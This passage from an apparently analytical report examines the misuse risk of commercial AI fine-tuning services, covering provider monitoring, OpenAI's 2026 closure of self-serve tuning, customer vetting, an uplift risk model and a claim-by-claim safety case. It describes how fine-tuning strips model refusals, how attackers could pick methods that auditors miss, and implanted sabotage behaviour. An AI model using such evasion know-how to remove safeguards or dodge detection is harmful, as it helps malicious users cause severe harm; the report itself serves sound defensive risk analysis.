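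When OpenAI doesn't retain a customer's data, its cybersecurity checks also block individual suspicious requests, which partly makes up for staff being unable to read the traffic later. Exceptions like these are reasonable for a hospital or a security firm, but they make it more important for the provider to know who its customers are.

### What a provider can do after a discovery

The measures that OpenAI and Microsoft describe act on users and accounts. Microsoft, for instance, may suspend or end a customer's access for severe or repeated abuse. A provider could also withdraw just the tuned model, because the provider holds the only copy. It would have to act quickly and also withdraw the saved checkpoints and any later models built on the tuned model, or the customer could switch to a near-identical version.

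The next step is to find out what else the customer did. The training file can show what the customer wanted the model to learn, and the provider can search for similar files in other accounts, which may belong to the same person or to someone using the same method. If the logs are gone, staff can still test the tuned model to learn what help it would have given, but they can't learn from it what the customer actually received.

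Evidence of misuse can be lost before a provider investigates. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days and discovers misuse on 15 April can read back only to about 16 March, even if the customer started in January. Customers of both companies can also delete their training files and tuned models. A provider could preserve the remaining logs, files and models by freezing them as soon as monitoring flags an account, if its privacy terms allow that. Neither company says whether it does this.

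Anthropic has shown that a closed provider can act when it detects possible misuse. CBS News reports that the company found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The report doesn't suggest that anyone had fine-tuned the model.

The developer of an open-weight model can't filter or monitor its use once people have downloaded the weights, because the developer never sees their requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals someone has removed.

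## Deciding which models and customers get fine-tuning access

A provider can also refuse to sell fine-tuning for a particular model, or sell it only to certain customers. Like a defence built into training, refusing all customers works even if the provider can't tell who is malicious, but it also affects honest customers. Someone without fine-tuning access can still attack the model with clever prompts, though these did less damage in Murphy and colleagues' tests.

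### How OpenAI closed its service

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers start jobs without involving the company's staff. OpenAI is cutting off customers in stages and retiring the models on separate dates.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New jobs for organisations that have never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
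| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for everyone else |
| 14 January 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions |

Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, so a customer who trains one on 6 January will have about eight days to use it.

OpenAI announced the last of these dates on 14 October, three months ahead, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice, so it isn't evidence of a safety problem.

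In an email to developers quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI said it was closing the service because newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. It said prompting had become "cheaper and faster" and fewer customers needed fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't mention misuse in the quoted passages or in its timeline. Customers guessed at other commercial motives. One, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether the company wanted to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of computing power.

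### The newest models were never on the list

When the closure began, OpenAI's customers could use supervised and preference fine-tuning on the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini. These models were all released in April 2025, nearly 13 months before OpenAI stopped accepting new customers.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but never offered it for self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers reports that OpenAI won't add any models while it winds the service down. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), so ordinary OpenAI customers will never have been able to fine-tune it.

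### What other providers offer

Microsoft offers more of OpenAI's models for fine-tuning than OpenAI does. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and o4-mini, along with GPT-5 in a private preview. By 30 May 2026, Microsoft had moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated GA", which suggests general availability for customers it approves. Microsoft also describes a form of this training in which GPT-5 learns to call the customer's own tools while it reasons. This is closer than the standard method, which scores single answers, to how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss in their worst-case test.

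Google seems to let ordinary customers fine-tune its newer models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can start a tuning job themselves from a web console or their own software. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), an aggregator's summary of Google's documentation, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Gemini 2.5 series. The only Pro model on that list is Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite the headline. The older models may not stay available for long. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to send ordinary Gemini API requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December.

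Anthropic has been more restrictive. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon's cloud as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024 that customers can tune in a single region. AWS gives 10 September 2026 as the model's end date in certain regions. If those include the tuning region, customers no longer have any Claude model to tune there.

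Some services fine-tune open models. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), the cloud company Crusoe fine-tunes open-weight models on customers' data and lets customers download the resulting weights. Google also tunes its open Gemma 4 models for customers, as Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes.

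| Provider and date | Models | Methods | Who may apply | Checks disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2026 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Data screening; safety test after tuning |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, GPT-5 | Supervised and, for most, preference; reinforcement for o4-mini and GPT-5 | Azure subscribers; only existing customers for GPT-4o, and selected customers for GPT-5 | Data screening; safety test after tuning; content filter |
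| Google, June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 series | Supervised | Google Cloud customers | Murphy and colleagues found no data screening in 2025 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | Amazon's Nova models, Meta's Llama models | Training on the customer's data | AWS customers | None in AWS's list of errors |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku, possibly until September 2026 | Training on the customer's examples | AWS customers, in one region | Murphy and colleagues recorded data screening in 2025 |
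| Mistral, through Microsoft | Ministral 3B, a small model | Supervised, in preview | Azure subscribers | Not stated for this model |
| Crusoe, July 2026 | A library of open-weight models | Training on the customer's data | Crusoe's cloud customers | Not stated |

### Selling only older or smaller models

Most of the closed models in the table are old, small or both. This limits the harm a malicious customer can do, and it makes an inability argument easier because the developer only has to show that the tunable models aren't dangerous.

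But a model's age is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. If OpenAI had let customers tune any model at least 13 months old, GPT-5 would have qualified in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 with automatic checks for dangerous information, and the model still contained the same knowledge a year later. Providers would do better to choose models by testing what each model can do without refusals and after further training.

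Many honest customers lose little by using a small model. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* recommends tuning for classification, working with a company's own APIs and interpreting industry data, none of which obviously needs a frontier model. Tuned small models are also fast, which matters when users are waiting for a response.

Customers who need a larger model lose more. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer running a live service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro asks what to move to. Google was then due to shut down that model on 17 June 2026, and customers couldn't yet tune any Gemini 3 model. The list StreamingMeme published three days before that date included newer Flash models but no newer Pro model, so the customer would have had to choose between a smaller tuned model and a larger untuned one.

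### Selling to vetted customers

A provider can offer a stronger model only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o fine-tuning with "a handful of trusted partners" before opening it to other developers. One partner, Cosine, trained a coding assistant on examples of software engineers at work. OpenAI says the assistant achieved the best results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. OpenAI's restriction was temporary, but a provider could make vetting permanent for models it considers too risky to sell openly.

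OpenAI's 2026 cut-offs also restricted which customers could fine-tune models, but the restriction was based on past use, which is weak evidence of trustworthiness. A malicious customer who had tuned a model before May and kept using it could still start new jobs, while a hospital that had never tried the service couldn't.

A provider vetting fine-tuning customers would ask who they are, what the tuned model is for and who will use it. Providers already run similar approval processes, such as OpenAI's for life scientists who want a less restricted service.

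Vetting customers could stop malicious jobs that an audit of each job would miss. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious, Egler and colleagues' auditor would miss about 4.4 malicious jobs and flag about 100 innocent ones. Suppose vetting first turned away nine of the malicious jobs and half of the innocent ones. The auditor would then miss 0.44 malicious jobs on average and raise about 50 false alarms, but 4,995 innocent jobs would never run. If vetting also turned away nine-tenths of the innocent jobs, it would do no better than admitting a tenth of customers at random.

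Vetting an organisation also doesn't cover everyone inside it. An employee could misuse the account, someone could steal the password, or a saboteur could add bad examples to an honest company's training file. Microsoft partly guards against this by letting customers give staff different permissions. Someone with the Foundry User role can train a model, but only an Owner can deploy it. This could stop a single malicious employee, but not a company whose owners are malicious. Vetting also doesn't screen out careless customers, who would pass it without lying.

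Vetting customers mainly burdens people who find it hard to prove who they are or to wait for approval, such as students, new companies and independent developers. It could also reduce outside scrutiny. Qi and colleagues, for example, ran their 2023 experiments with an ordinary customer's access. A provider that admits only established companies would learn about fewer of its own weaknesses unless it gave safety researchers a separate way to get access.

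### Projects run by the provider

The provider can also do the fine-tuning itself. In April 2024, OpenAI expanded a programme in which customers work with its researchers to build custom models. A malicious customer would have to deceive specialists who examine the data and discuss the model's purpose.

This arrangement also makes some defences more practical, because staff working on a single project could manually adjust a method like Tian and colleagues' and check that the model still learned the customer's task.

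The work doesn't scale, though. If each model on OpenAI's self-serve service had taken one employee a week, 100,000 models would have taken about 2,000 years of work. Provider-run projects therefore suit a few large customers with valuable tasks, and a small company that wants to sort its support tickets probably couldn't afford one. Some large customers might also object, because the provider's staff would have to see data that an automated service can process without anyone reading it.

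### Limiting the data and the method

Providers can keep a service open while restricting what a job may contain. OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten examples, but ten were enough for Qi and colleagues to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Microsoft says that so few examples aren't "enough to noticeably influence model responses", which may be true for ordinary tasks, where customers want the model to learn something subtle.

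Raising the minimum number of training examples wouldn't help much, because a malicious customer could reach it by adding harmless examples without weakening the attack much. It might also force honest customers with only 50 good examples to add worse ones.

Limiting training length has a similar problem. Llama 2 lost most of its refusals in far fewer updates than even OpenAI's small weather example used. A limit strict enough to protect refusals would prevent most useful training, at least if the model has no other defence.

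Charging more wouldn't deter refusal removal, because the attack can cost less than a dollar. Microsoft introduced a developer tier on its cloud that runs jobs on spare capacity at half its global price. This helps small companies and students, but it also makes repeated attempts cheaper for a malicious customer.

Restricting the training method might be more useful. For GPT-5, Microsoft offers only reinforcement fine-tuning, so customers can't directly train the model to copy their answers. This makes it harder to add knowledge but doesn't protect refusals, since OpenAI researchers used the same kind of training to remove refusals from gpt-oss.

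The provider would also have to control the grader, for instance by limiting customers to a few approved graders. But honest customers often need a grader that can judge the quality of an explanation, and Microsoft has been widening the choice of graders. In April 2026, it added GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions.

### Closing the service altogether

Closing a fine-tuning service removes the risk of new malicious jobs, and the provider no longer has to argue that its checks are good enough. Honest customers lose less if an untuned model can do the same work well.

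OpenAI's claim that newer models reduce the need for tuning has some support. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, founder of an AI consultancy, as saying that fine-tuning works but has become too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, thinks a small group of companies is training more than ever while most others have stopped. Sawers's article appeared on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for working with untuned models, and both commentators work in the same market.

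Demand for fine-tuning hasn't disappeared, however. When Microsoft extended support for tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models. Microsoft had a commercial reason to advertise this, but companies don't usually extend products that nobody uses.

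OpenAI names GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the models it is retiring in January. Digital Matters notes that Luna costs less per token than any of them, but that it reasons before answering by default, which can make replies slower and more expensive. Customers also lose what they spent preparing data and training the old model. They can still reuse the data elsewhere, and some will use it to fine-tune an open-weight model.

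## Estimating the risk that remains

A provider that keeps selling fine-tuning needs to estimate how much harm could still get past its checks. Detection rates alone aren't enough, because the harm also depends on how many people try, how long they persist and what they could have done without the service. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) combine these quantities in an "uplift model" in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their example is an assistant that users can only prompt, but a provider could extend the method to fine-tuning.

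### The uplift model

The uplift model estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds in a year through one route, such as helping novices make a particular kind of weapon. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer estimates the yearly harm in three situations: without the assistant (the baseline risk), with a helpful-only assistant, and with the assistant and its safeguards. The formula is the same each time:

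R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the expected number of attempts in a year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, for instance in deaths.
- f(t) describes willingness to spend time, meaning how likely a person is to give the project t hours before stopping.
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after t hours.

Only p changes between the three situations. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the baseline risk. (The paper's printed formula for the baseline uses the success curve for the helpful-only assistant, which appears to be a misprint.)

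Specialists in the threat estimate a, D, f and the baseline success curve. Tests of the helpful-only model help them estimate the second curve. To estimate the third curve, the developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as useful as the helpful-only model's answer, and records how many hours of evasion the team needed.

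If a person needs E(r) hours of evasion to get r answers, and would make Q requests per hour with a helpful-only model, then:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_helpful-only(r/Q)

Someone facing safeguards reaches a given stage of the project E(r) hours later than someone without them, or never reaches it if they run out of time first.

The formula can underestimate risk when safeguards are strong. It assumes that people keep struggling with the assistant, so their estimated chance of success can fall below the baseline. A real person could give up on the assistant and go back to textbooks, so the developer should never estimate the safeguarded risk as lower than the baseline.

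Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain estimate is generally better than none. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false but say developers can make all of them conservative.

The developer then needs a threshold to compare the result with, so it has to put numbers on the wording of its safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That suggests a size for D, but the developer also has to decide how much expected harm per year it will accept.

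### Paying once or paying for every request

Fine-tuning changes E(r) because a person who removes refusals by fine-tuning does most of the work once, while a person who gets around them by prompting may have to work on each request separately. If prompting takes 2 hours per request and producing a tuned model takes 20 hours, the two methods take the same time for 10 requests. For 100 requests, prompting takes 200 hours and fine-tuning still takes 20.

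An invented example shows how this affects the risk. Ten people a year each spend 400 hours on a project that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Each would make one request to the assistant for every four hours of other work. Without the assistant, each has a 0.2% chance of success. With a helpful-only assistant, the chance is 1% × (t/400)², where t is the number of hours they have for the project itself.

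| Situation | Hours left for the project | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Deaths added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 400 | 0.2% | 20 | 0 |
| Helpful-only assistant | 400 | 1% | 100 | 80 |
| Safeguards, evaded by prompting | 267 | 0.44% | 44 | 24 |
| Safeguards, evaded with a tuned model | 380 | 0.90% | 90 | 70 |

The safeguards prevent most of the added deaths when people can only prompt the model, but only about an eighth of them once people can fine-tune it.

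The gap between the two routes depends on how much time people are willing to spend. In this example, prompting takes up a third of a person's time, however long they spend. A one-off 20-hour task takes up 20% of the time of someone who will spend 100 hours, but only 2% for someone who will spend 1,000. It therefore slows the most determined people least, and they are also the most likely to succeed.

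Prompting can also be a one-time effort if someone finds a universal jailbreak and reuses it. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks, so a jailbreak may not work for long. A fine-tuned model has its own weights, so retraining the original doesn't repair it, and the provider has to find and withdraw it.

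Each request to a tuned model may also take some time, because filters outside the model still check inputs and outputs. If evading them took half an hour per request, 100 requests would take 70 hours in total, still about a third of the time prompting would take.

A provider that wants to use the uplift model for a fine-tuning service therefore has to let its red team fine-tune the AI model. Clymer and colleagues say the red team should have at least as much access as the people it represents. A team that could only prompt would not measure how much effort misuse takes when customers can fine-tune. If customers can also add dangerous skills, the helpful-only curve should come from a version that the developer has trained further.

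These customers are unlikely to run out of money before they run out of time or new accounts. If a job cost $120, a budget of $30,000 would buy 250 jobs.

### What detection adds

The 20 hours in the example assume that the provider catches nothing. Let each fine-tuning job cost F hours to prepare, let the provider catch it with probability d, and let a new account cost A hours after each failure. If every job has the same chance of being caught, a person needs 1/(1 − d) jobs on average to get one through. All but the last of these fail, so the person also needs d/(1 − d) new accounts:

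expected cost = F/(1 − d) + A × d/(1 − d)

The table uses F = 10 and A = 5. The 56.2% is the detection rate of Egler and colleagues' auditor with all its tools, described under post-tuning tests.

| Chance of being caught | Expected number of jobs | Expected hours | Chance of success within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 56.2% | 2.3 | 29 | 82% |
| 90% | 10 | 145 | 27% |
| 99% | 100 | 1,495 | 3% |

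Improvements matter most near the top. Raising detection from 90% to 99% adds 1,350 hours, while going from nothing to 56.2% adds only 19.

The average can make a service look safer than it is. At 56.2% detection, 44% of malicious customers get through on their first try, which takes 10 hours. At 99% detection, if 100 people each spent 40 hours trying, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded, and that person could then let others use the tuned model. The uplift model therefore needs the full distributions of how much effort is required and how long people will keep trying, not just the averages.

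Clymer and colleagues suggest having a second team work out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity. The main red team keeps its accounts throughout, and the developer adds hours to that team's score whenever it would have banned someone.

Identity checks are more useful if some bans are permanent. Let b be the chance that a ban keeps a person out for good. Someone with unlimited patience would then get a job through with probability

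(1 − d) ÷ (1 − d × (1 − b)).

Suppose a malicious customer keeps trying until an attempt goes undetected or they are permanently banned. If each detected attempt has a 50% chance of leading to a permanent ban, the probability that the customer eventually gets an attempt past detection is 61% at a detection rate of 56.2% and about 2% at a rate of 99%. Without permanent bans, it is 100% in both cases.

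Monitoring after release can make an attacker repeat work that would otherwise be needed only once. If the provider withdraws each tuned model after 20 harmful requests, an attacker who needs 100 answers has to get five models past detection. At 56.2% detection, that takes about 166 hours, including the time to replace the four accounts lost with the withdrawn models. Prompting would take 200 hours, so fine-tuning is only slightly faster. At 90% detection, the five models would take about 745 hours, so a sensible attacker would go back to prompting.

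A provider can therefore stop fine-tuning from adding risk without perfect detection, as long as misusing fine-tuning is harder than the easiest other way of getting equally good answers. It should leave some margin, because prompts that evade filters often make the answers worse.

### When attackers learn

The formula for expected effort assumes that a second malicious job is as likely to be caught as the first. But a customer learns something from each rejection, especially if the provider says which categories failed. Suppose each failure halves the chance of being caught next time. The expected effort then falls from 29 hours to 21 if that chance starts at 56.2%, and from 1,495 hours to 34 if it starts at 99%. Learning matters far more in the second case because almost all of the 1,495 hours came from repeating a job nearly certain to fail.

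Attackers can also choose their method. Egler and colleagues' 56.2% detection rate is an average over eight kinds of attack, and some were much harder to detect than others. If the auditor caught half of the known methods 95% of the time and the other half 17.4% of the time, the average would still be 56.2%. But an attacker would need only about 13 hours with a method the auditor usually misses, compared with 295 with a method it usually catches. Published research helps attackers choose, and Egler and colleagues say that attackers can still frequently evade their detector.

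In its safety argument, the provider should therefore use the detection rate for the least detectable attack that a malicious customer could realistically carry out. The attack that the auditor catches least often requires a misaligned teacher model, so it deserves less weight than one that requires only a text file and a published recipe.

The provider also learns, for instance by adding each failed job to its detector's tests. If it does this well, d rises with each attempt instead of falling. Nobody has published measurements of which side learns faster on a real service, so a cautious provider would have its red team keep trying for months, as Clymer and colleagues recommend for deployed models.

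Clymer and colleagues' uplift model also treats different people's attempts as independent, which is wrong when one person shares a method with many others. To account for this, they simulate a year in which attempts begin at random times and the safeguards stop working completely at some point. People who are partway through a project then keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with a helpful-only model.

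In Clymer and colleagues' example run, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold after the safeguards failed, because harmful projects take a long time. The hypothetical developer promises to fix a problem within one month of identifying it, which leaves it two months to notice that the safeguards have failed. If a method of evading a fine-tuning service's checks stayed secret for ten weeks, the fix would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that a person could cause within days.

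### Open-weight models as the baseline

Besides prompting or fine-tuning a closed model, a malicious customer can download an open-weight model and strip its safeguards. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, describes how journalists did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The tool's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

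The baseline in the uplift model is a world without the developer's assistant but with open-weight models, so the assistant adds less as those models improve. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't clearly better. When the open model had to score higher than the closed one, the lag was six months.

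Epoch AI warns that it may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best closed models.

Open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but this matters less for fine-tuning because most of the closed models that customers can tune are not at the frontier either. The table compares several of these closed models with two open-weight models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of general ability.

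| Model | Index score, May 2026 | Who can fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 156.3 | Google Cloud customers |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | Anyone |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Microsoft customers with approval |
| o4-mini | 146.9 | Microsoft customers |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 140.8 | Anyone |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.6 | Existing OpenAI customers; Microsoft customers |

Someone who removes GPT-4.1's refusals gets a model that scores well below Kimi K2.6, an open model whose refusals they could have removed instead. The argument that this adds little risk is weaker for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored nearly five points higher than Kimi K2.6, although the uncertainty ranges overlap and newer open models may have caught up.

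A general index is also a weak guide to a particular danger. Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against a whole network it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its successor GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in October 2026.

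None of these comparisons covers biology. A provider that uses open-weight models as its baseline would have to remove the safeguards from the best one and test it on the same dangerous tasks as its own fine-tuned models.

Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable closed models. A fine-tuning service may still appeal to someone who doesn't know how to run or alter an open model, but ready-made versions with their safeguards removed have reduced that advantage.

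### Does the comparison excuse added risk?

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

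If a malicious customer can get the same help elsewhere with less effort, refusing to sell fine-tuning prevents almost no harm and deprives honest customers of a useful service.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. One problem is that the comparison measures only added risk, not the total. In the invented example above, the assistant without safeguards added 80 expected deaths a year to a baseline of 20. If somebody released an equally capable open-weight model and people stripped its safeguards, the baseline would rise to 100 and the assistant would add nothing. The developer's case would look much stronger, even though the baseline would be five times as high.

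Small increases can also compound. If five developers in turn each accept a risk 5% above the current baseline, the total risk rises by 28%, even though each developer added only 5%.

The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes it as a period when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A provider that let malicious customers remove a frontier model's safeguards would take away that time, even if an open model caught up a few months later. In the invented example, fine-tuning adds about 46 expected deaths a year beyond what prompting allows, which is about 15 over a four-month lag and 27 over a seven-month lag.

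Some people think open models also reduce the harm by helping defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In the uplift model, better defences would lower D or the chance of success for people using either closed or open models. A provider could include that effect only with evidence that the defences were already in place.

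The comparison is a sound estimate of what a fine-tuning service adds, and for an old model like GPT-4.1 it may show that the service adds very little general capability. But it is a poor reason to relax safeguards on a model that is more capable than the open ones. A developer that uses it should publish the total risk next to the added risk, so that reviewers can see whether low added risk comes from good safeguards or a worse baseline. OpenAI's position may also change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is revising the framework that contains the clause.

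## A safety argument for fine-tuning access, claim by claim

The uplift model calculates a risk figure from estimates about attackers and safeguards, so the figure is only as good as those estimates. Clymer and colleagues therefore place the model inside a safety case that sets out each claim the developer relies on and the evidence for it. Their example covers an assistant that people can only prompt. A provider that sells fine-tuning can't reuse this safety case unchanged, but can check which claims still hold and replace the rest.

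### Where fine-tuning strains the published case

Clymer and colleagues defend the claim that an assistant with safeguards doesn't raise the risk from one class of harm above a threshold, T. They rest it on three smaller claims:

- The assistant can add that much risk in only one way, by helping novices along a particular pathway.
- Risk through that pathway stays below T while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own policies.
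- The safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

Most of the evidence is about how well the safeguards work. The developer has to show that its tests err on the side of caution, that the risk predicted from them for a month ahead is below T, and that it will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of finding the problem. Fine-tuning makes six parts of this case harder to support.

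| Claim | Clymer and colleagues' evidence | What fine-tuning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comes by one pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests | Customers can also implant harmful behaviour, which no novice has to ask for |
| The tested safeguards stand in for the deployed ones | The only difference is that the developer patches jailbreaks more often during the test | Every tuned model has its own weights, and its refusals may be gone |
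| The red team is better than real attackers | The developer hires skilled people, pays for success and gives them at least as much access as attackers have | A red team that can only prompt has less access than a customer |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Nobody able to poison the model would want to help novices make pathogens | A customer who wants that help can supply the training data |
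| The developer fixes problems within a month | The developer's own policies | Patching the original model doesn't repair the tuned ones |
| The safeguards stay in place | No outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them | Any customer can try to remove the refusals |

Two of these claims become false as written. In the original setting, poisoning the model would require slipping data into the developer's own training, and Clymer and colleagues reasonably think that anyone who tried this would have aims other than helping a lone novice. But a fine-tuning service accepts training data from anyone who pays. The claim that no outsider could remove the safeguards fails for the same reason, at least for refusals, though classifiers outside the model stay in place.

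The other claims need changes. Clymer and colleagues admit that a safety case like theirs is hard to make when a class of harm has many pathways. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work, reasoning that someone who can't get help with those can't get help with the rest. That should still work when fine-tuning removes refusals, because Qi and colleagues' tuned models also answered kinds of requests that weren't in the training files. It doesn't work for sabotage, where the victim has asked for something innocent.

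As with the uplift model, the red team has to be able to fine-tune. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' original case doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's requests, except through routine patching, so that the safeguards don't become good at stopping only that team. A provider should likewise not train its data filter on the red team's files and then report how well the filter catches them.

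### A version for a fine-tuning service

The provider's top claim would be that selling fine-tuning for a stated list of models, by stated training methods, doesn't raise expected severe harm above its threshold. Four claims could support it:

- Inability: no model that a customer could produce through the service could cause severe harm, even with every safeguard gone.
- Safeguards: the data screening, limits on training, post-tuning tests and filters make misuse slow and difficult.
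- Access: few malicious customers get to fine-tune a model at all.
- Withdrawal: the provider finds harmful tuned models and shuts them down before anyone can do severe harm with them.

The claims about safeguards, access and withdrawal resemble the robustness, trust-based access and usage monitoring claims that OpenAI lists in its *Preparedness Framework* for use against malicious users. OpenAI wants one or more of these to cover every plausible known route to severe harm. If the inability claim holds, a provider needs the other three mainly for lesser harms and as a backup. If it doesn't, the safety argument depends on those three together.

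### Inability

The evidence for this claim comes from capability tests that a developer runs on helpful-only and further-trained versions of each model. A provider can also cite test results from a stronger model. If a helpful-only version of that model scored below the danger level on every relevant test, a weaker model without refusals probably would too, though customers might still train the weaker one on the skill it lacks.

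Tests can't prove that a capability is absent. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. Murphy and colleagues add that nobody can test for severe harm by actually causing it, and that criminals could use a detailed public test as a manual. Developers therefore rely on harmless stand-ins, which leaves doubt about what the scores mean.

That doubt matters because the harm is so large. The assistant in the earlier invented example would add 80 expected deaths a year if it had no safeguards. If the developer were 95% sure that the assistant was too weak to help, the remaining 5% would still mean 4 expected deaths a year. To meet Buhl and colleagues' one-in-ten-million threshold on the inability claim alone, the developer would have to put the chance that the claim is wrong at no more than about one in 800,000, and no set of capability tests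 justifies that much confidence.

The provider can reduce the doubt by offering only models that scored far below the danger level and giving up the claim in borderline cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets new AI laws, reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. A provider that applied this rule to fine-tuning would not offer any model with an uncertain result. It would also have reason to keep some safeguards on the weaker models it does offer.

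Better open-weight models don't make the claim easier to defend, at least in biology. OpenAI defines its High level for biology by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model at that level stays there even if a free model becomes equally capable.

Sabotage needs a separate argument, since it takes no rare skill. The provider could base one on how much traffic each tuned model handles, which it can see, and require a fuller audit above a certain volume. An implant in a chatbot with a handful of users is much less likely to do damage on the scale of a major cyberattack. The exception is an agent with powerful permissions inside one important organisation, and the provider can't see those permissions unless it asks the customer.

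### Safeguards

The most useful evidence here is how many hours a red team needs to get useful answers when it goes through the whole service, from uploading a file to questioning the finished model. OpenAI proposes a similar measure, the red team's success for a given amount of resources.

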